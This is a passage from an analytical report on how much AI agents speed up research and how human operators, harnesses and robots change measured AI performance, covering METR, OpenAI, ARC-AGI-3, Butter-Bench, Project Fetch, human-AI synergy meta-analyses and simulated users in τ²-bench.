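Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also refused a few requests for data. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepts that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to verify. METR was free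 to publish its own conclusions, and KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Publishing a conclusion unwelcome to Anthropic is some evidence of METR's independence, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement without seeing the data.

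### What eightfold code implies

Kwa inferred from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code that coding agents alone make its researchers more than twice as productive. METR's *Notes* says that this inference relies on standard economic assumptions and that the choice of assumption matters a great deal.

An eightfold rise in code is hard to reconcile with the bottleneck formula. If every finished project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, code can grow only as fast as finished projects do. If coding was 60% of the work before AI, both could grow at most 2.5 times. For them to grow eight times, coding must have been at least 87.5% of the work. Since researchers also plan experiments and interpret results, it is much more likely that Anthropic's staff now do more coding relative to other work, or that a line of code accomplishes less than it used to.

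Another common assumption is that people keep spending the same share of their time on coding and do more of it as it gets faster. Output then grows by a factor of 8^s, where s is that share. The factor is 1.5 if coding takes a fifth of their time, 2 if it takes a third, and 2.8 if it takes half.

In this simple version, Kwa's "more than twofold" gain requires coding to have made up more than a third of the work, which is plausible for people who build AI models. The gain is smaller if the new lines are less useful than the old ones. If eight times as many lines are only four times as useful in total, a one-third share gives a gain of 1.6 times instead of 2. So the argument makes a doubling for individual researchers plausible but doesn't establish it. Like the polls, it also concerns individuals, and the company still has to turn their extra output into a better model.

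### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use agents than about how much agents speed up the company. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), released on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

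OpenAI acknowledges that some of this improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to give to agents. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. People choose what to delegate and have to find and repair the failures, so a success rate of 46% doesn't mean that agents do 46% of the research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable time to correct.

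OpenAI asked researchers what share of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents do at least as much as 100 without them, each person with agents does at least 1.67 times as much. The implied gain for the team is smaller if adding people brings diminishing returns. These answers are still opinions, but people probably think harder when asked about giving up colleagues than when asked how many times faster they feel.

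OpenAI also measured its output by how fast its models improve. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's own figure for the best models from any company is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's recent pace is therefore only about 17% faster, although the amount of work its agents do per researcher has grown 11-fold since May.

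The comparison with Epoch's trend is rough, because the two figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods. It may also miss recent gains, because agent use increased most over the summer and autumn, after OpenAI had begun developing many of the models in the trend. But the contrast is a good reason not to measure progress by agent activity. OpenAI cautioned in September that more lines of code don't necessarily mean more research progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

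### Are the bottlenecks getting smaller?

This evidence may mean that bottlenecks hold back most of the gain. In ordinary software companies, the gain shrinks at nearly every stage between writing code and reaching users. At OpenAI, people still supply most of the central ideas, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers say agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. As agents take over the easier tasks, the hard ones take up more of the remaining time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) says this shift could constrain OpenAI's progress, as could a shortage of computing power.

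The other reading is that a doubling at a leading AI company is already a very large gain, and probably a growing one. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times. The kinds of work left to people are also changing. OpenAI's pre-training researchers attributed all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra to people, but for GPT-6.2 Astra they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, and one researcher credited Codex with key insights.

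For ordinary software companies, the evidence better supports the first reading. Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in completed features, and the company that doubled its pull requests did so partly by letting a larger share go without human review. For AI research, METR's result favours the second reading, but most of the evidence behind it is hidden, and OpenAI's own index shows a much smaller change.

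The two readings disagree mainly about whether the share of work that AI can speed up will keep growing. If AI makes half the work 12 times faster, the work as a whole gets done 1.8 times faster. Extending the same speedup to 80% of the work would raise the overall figure to 3.8 times, while making the first half instant would raise it only to 2 times. Agents' success rates on the kinds of task they usually still fail, such as launching training runs and writing code for running models, are therefore a better early sign of further acceleration than the number of agents at work.

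## What changes when the operator is a machine?

In most of the trials so far, the operator was a person. The operator can also be a machine, either the harness around the model or physical equipment such as a robot. The harness can change a score a lot, even on a benchmark that seems to measure only the model.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by trial and error. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the benchmark's organizer, ARC Prize, gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same unpublished games.

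The harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets the model decide what to write in its notes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and replaces the conversation with a condensed version when it gets too long (compaction).

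OpenAI had pointed out this problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI benefits from harnesses that suit its models, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra found an even larger gain.

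| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. With reasoning set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter added 61 points, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must also affect the score.

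Which score to use depends on the question. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions. The adapter is a better guide to what people get from ChatGPT or Codex, where OpenAI says it uses the same two settings. Comparing one model's adapter score with another's standard score is an error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes many reports, including TNW's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

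"The model's score" is therefore already the score of a pair, and any shortfall calculated from it depends on which pair was tested. Suppose a person using Astra scored 80% on these games. With the same person and model, the shortfall would be 20 points if A came from the adapter and −17 points if it came from the Standard harness.

### How much does the harness usually matter?

The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is unusually large. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, although the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites two studies that found larger differences, with the best and worst harnesses 23.8 and 27.4 points apart. In the second study, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a harness that scores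 badly may only be poorly connected to the benchmark.

Researchers also disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared many systems across benchmarks and found that scores varied 5.2 times as much between models as between harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports nearly the opposite from 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, where changing the model moved scores by only 2.5 to 5 points. In six of nine comparisons, the model that scored higher in one harness scored lower in another.

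Several factors could explain why these results differ. A comparison will find large differences between models if it includes both weak and strong ones, but not if it includes only close rivals. The Harbor analysis estimates one average effect for each harness, so a harness that helps some models and hurts others can appear to make no difference. With 100 tasks, a rerun might reverse a five-point lead because it amounts to just five tasks.

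There is some evidence that a harness can suit one model and not another. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed a bank's conduct rules. qwen3.8-flash-next ranked first when the harness included a reviewer (93.6% of cases correct) and last when the model had to search for the rules (82.1%). Another model showed no detectable harness effect. The evidence that the effect differs between models was only suggestive (P = 0.07), but it is a good reason not to choose a model based on scores from a harness one won't be using.

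### A robot that passes the butter

Robots often use a language model to plan and a second model to turn the plan into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested the planning part at Andon Labs. The robot, which has wheels and a tray, is simple enough to work without a second model. The language model picks one action at a time, such as driving forward, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or sending a message.

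The full job was to collect butter in the kitchen, bring it to someone's desk and return to the charger within 15 minutes. Five smaller tasks tested parts of this work:

- finding packages near the exit
- working out which package contains butter
- noticing that the person has left their usual place
- waiting until the person confirms that they have taken the butter
- reaching the kitchen in steps of at most four metres.

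Each model attempted each task five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average success rate, at 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. Three people controlled the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance, and averaged 95%. The order of the leading models is uncertain, because Gemini succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts, only three more than GPT-5. The gap between models and people is much too large to be chance. All the models date from 2025, and Andon Labs does not appear to have published scores for newer ones.

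No model ever detected that the person was missing. The success rate for waiting for confirmation was also low, at 10% across the models, but people had trouble with this task too. The paper reports a 67% success rate for people in its results but 50% in its discussion of limitations. Sharrock and colleagues accept that their messaging setup may have contributed to the failures.

Some of the successes are doubtful as well. Claude Opus 4.1 reached the kitchen in three of five attempts, but the researchers attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of walls, and repeated failures let the robot drift around the corner until it was close enough.

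### A robot dog, with and without people

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in which eight employees with little robotics experience tried to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Anthropic randomly divided them into two teams of four and gave one team access to Claude, which wrote programs for the robot. That team completed seven of eight tasks, and the other completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

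Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot dog and its sensors. Online instructions were unreliable, and the team without Claude gave up on the easiest method until the organizers offered a hint. But that team was faster at writing a control program and at tracking the dog's position. With only one team in each group, a single mistake could explain much of the difference, so the trial is weak evidence about the size of the uplift.

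When the organizers tested Claude Opus 4.1 alone on the tasks before the experiment, it failed at the connection. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the other team 361.

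The experiment changed the model as well as removing the team, so the nineteenfold difference in speed doesn't show that the people slowed Claude down by that much. A team using Opus 4.7 might also have finished quickly. The two attempts without a team are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that the newer model made the difference.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control it well enough to bring it back.

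### A laboratory run by GPT-5

In the Active Site trial, novices had to carry out a model's advice by hand. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues instead connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. They wanted to reduce the cost of making a fluorescent protein in a mixture of cell extracts and chemicals, without living cells.

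GPT-5 designed plates of up to 78 different mixtures. Software checked that the laboratory could make them, robots mixed and incubated them, and an instrument measured how much protein each had produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. (The paper's larger total of 36,000 appears to include tests outside these rounds.)

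The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 calculated from the best published result. Both figures are for two-millilitre tubes, and people ran Ginkgo's tube tests by hand. Which recipe is best depends on the equipment used to make the protein. The $422 recipe produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells that the robots used for screening, probably because tubes let in more oxygen. The previous best recipe had produced about 0.25 in the wells. Another recipe, which cost $430 a gram in tubes, produced 0.72 grams per litre in the wells, although its results there varied widely.

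People also did a good deal of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions for the instruments, prepared the chemicals, and loaded and unloaded the machines. When identical mixtures gave very different results, they changed the stock solutions so the robots could dispense them more accurately. They bought ingredients GPT-5 had suggested and improved the cell extract and DNA. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the practical details still need experienced operators, and that the team had optimized production of only one protein.

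Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, which is a good record for GPT-5 and the checking software together. GPT-5's own error rate must have been higher, because some of its designs failed the checks. To make up for these failures, the researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed.

### What machines lose and what people lose

People are good at noticing when something has gone wrong, and they can look for a missing colleague or clear a path without being told to. In Butter-Bench, a model drove the robot over the edge of some stairs while trying to get a better photo of them. Claude Opus 4.1 turned too far while examining some packages, lost track of its position and abandoned the task. When the charging dock malfunctioned during early testing, someone standing beside the robot could have examined it. Claude Sonnet 3.5 instead responded to the repeated failures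 with pages of jokes, including a musical about docking. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce this response in newer models.

Timing is a separate difficulty. Grok 4 announced a butter delivery and sent the robot to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Steering a ball requires much faster corrections because each push changes where the next one should go. According to Epoch AI's review of robotics, typical robots are 3 to 10 times slower than people, but new objects and surroundings are a bigger obstacle than speed.

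Machines have an advantage over human operators when the instructions are right. The clinicians at Penda Health and the participants in the Oxford trial often didn't use good advice. Ginkgo's robots ran the designs the researchers selected and couldn't disregard them.

A machine follows bad instructions as reliably as good ones. Because of a unit error in GPT-5's code, the robots filled one plate with mixtures containing only glucose and ribose, which couldn't produce any protein. In Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. The dog kept going until an organizer grabbed it. A person given either instruction would probably have questioned it or stopped.

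Machines can lose instructions too, as the ARC-AGI-3 harness did when it dropped old messages. But a developer can fix that once for all later runs, which is much harder with a forgetful person. The model may also fail to follow instructions that the machine has preserved. Gemini ER 1.5, a model trained for robotics, kept asking questions after the prompt told it to ask only when necessary, and this caused three of its failures on the full butter task.

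### Finding the faulty part

When a model and its machine operator fail together, replacing one at a time while keeping the tasks, scoring and everything else the same can help locate the fault.

| Replacement | If the result improves | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Another model, same machine | The first model was limiting the result | The machine is at fault, or both models have the same weakness |
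| Same model, another machine | The first machine or its connection was limiting the result | The model is at fault, or both machines have the same weakness |
| A person controls the same machine | The machine can do the task, so the fault is in the model or its connection | The machine or the task itself may be at fault |

Butter-Bench used the third test. The people had the same robot and tools as the models, so the robot can't explain most of the gap between 40% and 95%. Project Fetch applied the test in two ways to the task of fetching a ball. Employees using the manufacturer's controller could nudge the ball back, so the dog was physically capable of it. But they could see the ball directly, while Claude's program depended on the dog's sensors. A researcher with more robotics experience then wrote a program that fetched the ball autonomously, which makes the sensors an unlikely cause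 and the program Claude wrote the most likely one.

The kind of failure can also help identify its cause. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that each harness had its own typical failures, such as idle loops in one and running out of turns in another, and that the same patterns appeared with both models. When a failure pattern persists after the model changes, the harness is probably the cause.

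Replacing one part at a time can still mislead when the parts affect each other, because the gain credited to each part can depend on the order of replacement. Switching from Sol (7.8%) to Astra (62.7%) in the standard harness adds 55 points, and then switching to the adapter adds another 37. If the adapter had come first and added 25 points, as similar settings did for Sol on the public games, Sol would have scored about 33%, and switching to Astra would have added 67 points instead of 55.

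The way to deal with this is to test every model with every machine, several times each. *MedicalHarness* (2026) uses such a grid to divide the variation in scores into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + variation between reruns

The interaction between a model and a harness is what the pairing gains or loses beyond their separate effects. Reruns are necessary because a difference between harnesses means little if the same harness's results vary as much from one run to the next. The conditions also have to be fair to each harness. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gave each model the same token budget in every harness, then considered whether Claude Code and Codex needed more tokens than the others.

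Testing every combination of conditions is practical for software but rarely for a laboratory. At Ginkgo, results jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best recipe. The staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so the results don't show how much each change contributed. Making the previous best recipe with the new materials would show how much the materials contributed. Having people or a conventional optimization program design mixtures for the same robots would then show how much GPT-5 added.

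## When does an operator raise the result above the model's own?

Few of the pairs described so far have outperformed both the operator and the model working alone. Researchers have pooled the results of many experiments to see whether this is typical.

### What the pooled experiments show

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of the systems were not generative, so the averages are out of date for current models.

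To put different measures on one scale, the researchers divided each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 on this scale is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Uplift averaged 0.64 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), so working with AI clearly helped people. Synergy was negative on average, meaning that the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

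| Experiments | Average synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on tasks that involved creating something could be due to chance, because there were only 34 such comparisons, but the difference between creating and deciding is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines ideas, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

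The results in the last two rows are partly due to arithmetic. Where people were better than the AI, synergy and uplift are the same, because both compare the pair with people alone. Where the AI was better, uplift was larger, at 0.74. Stronger AI helped people more, but it also raised the score the pair had to beat. The method also makes synergy look slightly worse than it is, because it compares the pair with the higher of two measured scores, and when the two are close, the higher one is often inflated by chance.

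Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for experiments, read the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Average uplift was 0.53 and average synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The synergy figure does not support the idea that the loss was disappearing, which the 2022 and 2023 studies in the original analysis might have suggested. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that those studies had shown no overall effect in either direction.

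When people were better than the AI, the gain from pairing them with it looks smaller in the newer data. Pairs outperformed people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were stronger. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for checking whether social science findings can be reproduced.

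Uplift (P = 0.005) and synergy (P = 0.031) were higher in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from others in several ways, so this association is tentative and needs follow-up.

The −0.35 rests on 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others never ran the AI alone. Leaving out eight outliers shrinks it to −0.20. The agents accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the models are probably well behind current ones. The researchers themselves checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading.

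Medicine has far fewer studies to pool. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Clinicians with a language model scored about 5 points higher on combined tests of diagnosis and management, but that average comes from only two studies, and a further study's result might fall anywhere from −32 to 41 points. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians working with the model did not consistently beat it.

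Some of the average loss may come from how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind the original meta-analysis. Most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their answers were right. The paper found tentative evidence of higher synergy in studies that gave this feedback. People who never find out when the AI was wrong have little chance of learning when to overrule it, whereas a developer or clinician often finds out eventually.

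### When does checking a model's work help?

Suppose a person reviews everything a model produces, and either leaves each output alone or changes it. The model is right with probability a. The reviewer fixes a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its correct outputs. The pair's score is then

J = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The first term is the share of outputs that were right and stay right, and the other is the share that were wrong and get fixed. The reviewer raises the result above the model's own if the fixes outnumber the spoiled outputs, so that (1 − a)c is greater than aw. Rearranged, the condition is

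a < c / (c + w)

For a reviewer who fixes half of the errors (c = 0.5) and spoils a tenth of the correct outputs (w = 0.1), the limit is 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%.

| Model alone | Right and left alone | Wrong and fixed | Pair | Effect of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 20% | 74% | +14 points |
| 80% | 72% | 10% | 82% | +2 points |
| 90% | 81% | 5% | 86% | −4 points |
| 99% | 89.1% | 0.5% | 89.6% | −9.4 points |

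The same reviewer, with no change in skill, improves the 60% model's results but worsens the 90% model's. A hundred outputs from the 60% model include 40 errors to fix and 60 correct outputs to spoil, while a hundred from the 90% model include 10 and 90. The pair's accuracy still rises with the model's, but by only 4 points for every 10, and it can never pass 90%. To improve on the 99% model, a reviewer who fixes half of its errors would have to spoil fewer than about one correct output in 200.

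An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows how much c and w can vary between tasks. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pair scored 69%, less than the AI alone. According to the formula, people must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors on the birds, even if they spoiled none of its correct answers. On the hotel reviews, they must have spoiled at least 5% of its correct answers, or about 24% if they fixed half of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. The two results fit that explanation but don't test it, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

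The formula leaves out several things:

- It treats every output as simply right or wrong, and every error as equally serious. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if the errors they catch are the dangerous ones.
- It ignores the reviewer's time.
- It compares the pair only with the model. Synergy also requires beating the reviewer, and someone who would score 80% without help loses 6 points by reviewing the 60% model instead.

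The most doubtful assumption is that c and w stay the same as the model gets better. A better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower c and make the reviewer start reducing the score sooner. But reviewers who learn that a model is reliable may also interfere less. If w fell from 0.1 to 0.02 and c stayed at 0.5, the reviewer would again be helping, raising the 90% model's score to 93%. Human review can therefore remain useful as the model improves, but the reviewer has to become more selective.

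### What if people and models make the same mistakes?

A person can fix more of a model's errors when they wouldn't have made the same ones. This is easiest to see in safety checks, where either the person or the model can raise the alarm. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) disputes the conclusion of LabSafety Bench, a benchmark on which no model passed 70% at identifying hazards, that current models are unsafe to use in laboratories. It objects that a laboratory worker would be looking for hazards as well, so a hazard goes unnoticed only if both miss it. If the worker spots 80% of hazards and the model 70%, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If the worker is tired on a night shift and spots only half, they miss 15%.

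Multiplying like this is correct only if the two make their errors independently. Radpour names correlated errors as the most dangerous case, but the published figures assume there are none, and the paper has no new data on how often they occur. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(person misses) × P(model misses, given that the person does)

Take 100 hazards, of which the person misses 20 and the model misses 30.

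| Overlap between their errors | Hazards the model misses among the person's 20 | Hazards the pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| As much as chance would produce | 6 | 6 |
| Complete | 20 | 20 |

If a person misses 20 of 100 hazards, a model that also misses all 20 of those adds nothing, even if it scores 70% on the benchmark. A weaker model can make a safer pair than a stronger one. If a 90% model's ten misses are all among the person's 20, the pair misses ten hazards. If a 60% model misses 40 hazards but only four of the person's 20, the pair misses four.

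The rule also relies on the person acting on every valid warning, but the clinicians at Penda Health fully followed fewer than a fifth of their alerts. In the middle row of the table, the model catches 14 of the person's 20 misses. If the person acts on half of those warnings, the pair misses 13 hazards instead of 6. Radpour treats false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards, but people who get many false alarms are likely to start ignoring the real ones. People may also look less carefully once a model is checking too.

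An operator and a model are likely to make some of the same errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people and models may rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. Some tasks are also hard for both. And an operator who defers to the model adopts its errors, even if the two would have disagreed when working separately.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured the overlap between human and model errors. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents, deception and other subjects to GPT-5-mini and to more than 420 people recruited online. On the 952 questions in the main test, the model scored 68.9%, and the majority answer among the people who saw each question scored 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of questions, compared with about 15.5% if the errors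 had been independent.

Even a perfect rule for choosing between the two answers would therefore have reached only about 78%. The best practical rule, which went by how confident each side was, reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone, and that difference could easily be chance. The rule did poorly because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. In the formula's terms, unaided people could have fixed at most 29% of the model's errors, so reviewers would have had to spoil fewer than 13% of its correct answers to break even.

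Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions on which the model was least confident. In one, participants saw the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17 points on questions where the model's own answer was right, but by only 5 points where it was wrong, and that smaller gain may be chance. People were mostly adopting the model's correct answers, which can raise a pair's accuracy to the model's level but not far above it.

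The other method had the model break each question into parts and give the person the ones it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, lowered it by 42 points on a set of very hard science questions, and failed at detecting deception. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the AI in the conversation was acting suspiciously. Dividing the work may well help in general, as the meta-analysis suggests, but the person can fix only the errors that the subtasks let them see. The participants were not experts and GPT-5-mini is a small model, so a specialist working with a stronger one could miss quite different things.

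### Should benchmarks score the pair?

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should make much more use of "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, the project's web page, sets out what such a test has to specify: who takes part, what they and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. It describes the score as a function of two inputs,

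Y = f(K, L)

where K is the model's budget of tokens or computing power and L is minutes of human time. Setting L to zero gives the model-alone score, and setting K to zero gives the operator-alone score. Between those extremes, one can ask how much another minute of a person's attention would add, which neither an ordinary benchmark nor a plain two-group trial can answer.

Without a person there, it is hard to tell whether an explanation helps someone catch an error or whether a model asks the right question. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that making an AI as accurate as possible by itself can make the human-AI team worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will fail. The paper adds that tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon already evaluate the person and the model together, and that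 looking at the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

The rest of the case is that developers improve what benchmarks measure, so benchmarks without people encourage them to build systems that replace people. This is plausible but hard to test while so few benchmarks include people. Kulveit and colleagues propose still testing every model alone, using simulated people while developing ways to collaborate, and keeping trials with real participants for systems close to release.

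*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a programming benchmark for human-AI pairs, gave tasks to 45 experienced programmers and five models. The models alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, the programmers alone 18.89%, and the programmers with AI 31.11%. That is a synergy of 12 points, but the choice of tasks accounts for some of it. *CentaurEval* kept a task template only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of its test versions and each of several leading models at most 10%. It also added tedious work to slow down anyone without AI. The results show that synergy is possible on tasks built to need both a programmer and a model, but not how common such tasks are. The benchmark also has a short life, because its tasks stop being useful once a new model can solve them alone.

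The most obvious objection to scoring pairs is that a trial with people needs ethical approval, recruitment and pay, while running a model on a fixed set of questions takes only hours. The Stanford project's evaluations are still in preparation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that researchers could share platforms and recruit participants through crowdsourcing.

A pair's score depends on who takes part. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from generative AI than other participants did (P < 0.001), so the cheapest participants may be a poor guide to what professionals would achieve. Kulveit and colleagues recommend testing the same people under several conditions and describing the participants clearly. They consider skill at working with AI a particularly important difference between people and suggest measuring it as a good place to start. These steps make a comparison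 of two models fairer, but they don't let us predict one group's score from another's.

Pair scores also go out of date quickly, an objection that Kulveit and colleagues don't address. A new model needs a new trial, and even with the same model the score can change as people get used to it. In the reviewer example, a trial with the 60% model would have shown that human review adds 14 points, but keeping the review after switching to the 90% model would have made the output worse. Reporting c and w along with the pair's score would help, because the formula could then give a first estimate for the new model, and a small trial could test whether reviewers still fix and spoil outputs at the old rates.

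## Can simulated users replace human operators in an evaluation?

Repeating a trial with people for every new model is expensive. The Oxford trial of medical advice paid its participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, before any other costs. A simulated user, a language model playing the part of the human, is much cheaper. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run through all 279 of its customer-service tasks costs about $40, including both the agent and the simulated customer. Developers can reuse the same simulated customers for each new model.

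Researchers set up a simulated user by giving a model a prompt with a role, a goal and the facts the user can reveal. One of the roles in τ²-bench is a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technical terms confusing, gets flustered easily and shares information only when the agent asks for it. Software then passes messages between the simulated user and the agent until the conversation ends, and a program scores the result.

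The original τ-bench, from 2024, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A simulated customer might want to return part of an order. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's written policy and use its tools to change the company's database. The agent succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should and its replies contain the required information.

### A user who has to act

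The simulated customers in τ-bench can only talk to the agent. τ²-bench adds technical support for phones, in which the customer has a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as turning airplane mode on or off. The agent can change the customer's account but can't operate the phone. If mobile data fails because of one setting on the account and another on the phone, the agent has to change the first and the customer has to change the second.

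Barres and colleagues built these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the action that repairs it and a check that the repair worked. Combining the faults gives 2,285 possible tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

The researchers then ran the same tasks without a user, giving the agent control of the phone as well as the account. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks when it had to guide a user, and its success rate was 18 points higher when it did everything itself. For o4-mini, the difference was 25 points. These differences are shortfalls (A − J) with a simulated operator.

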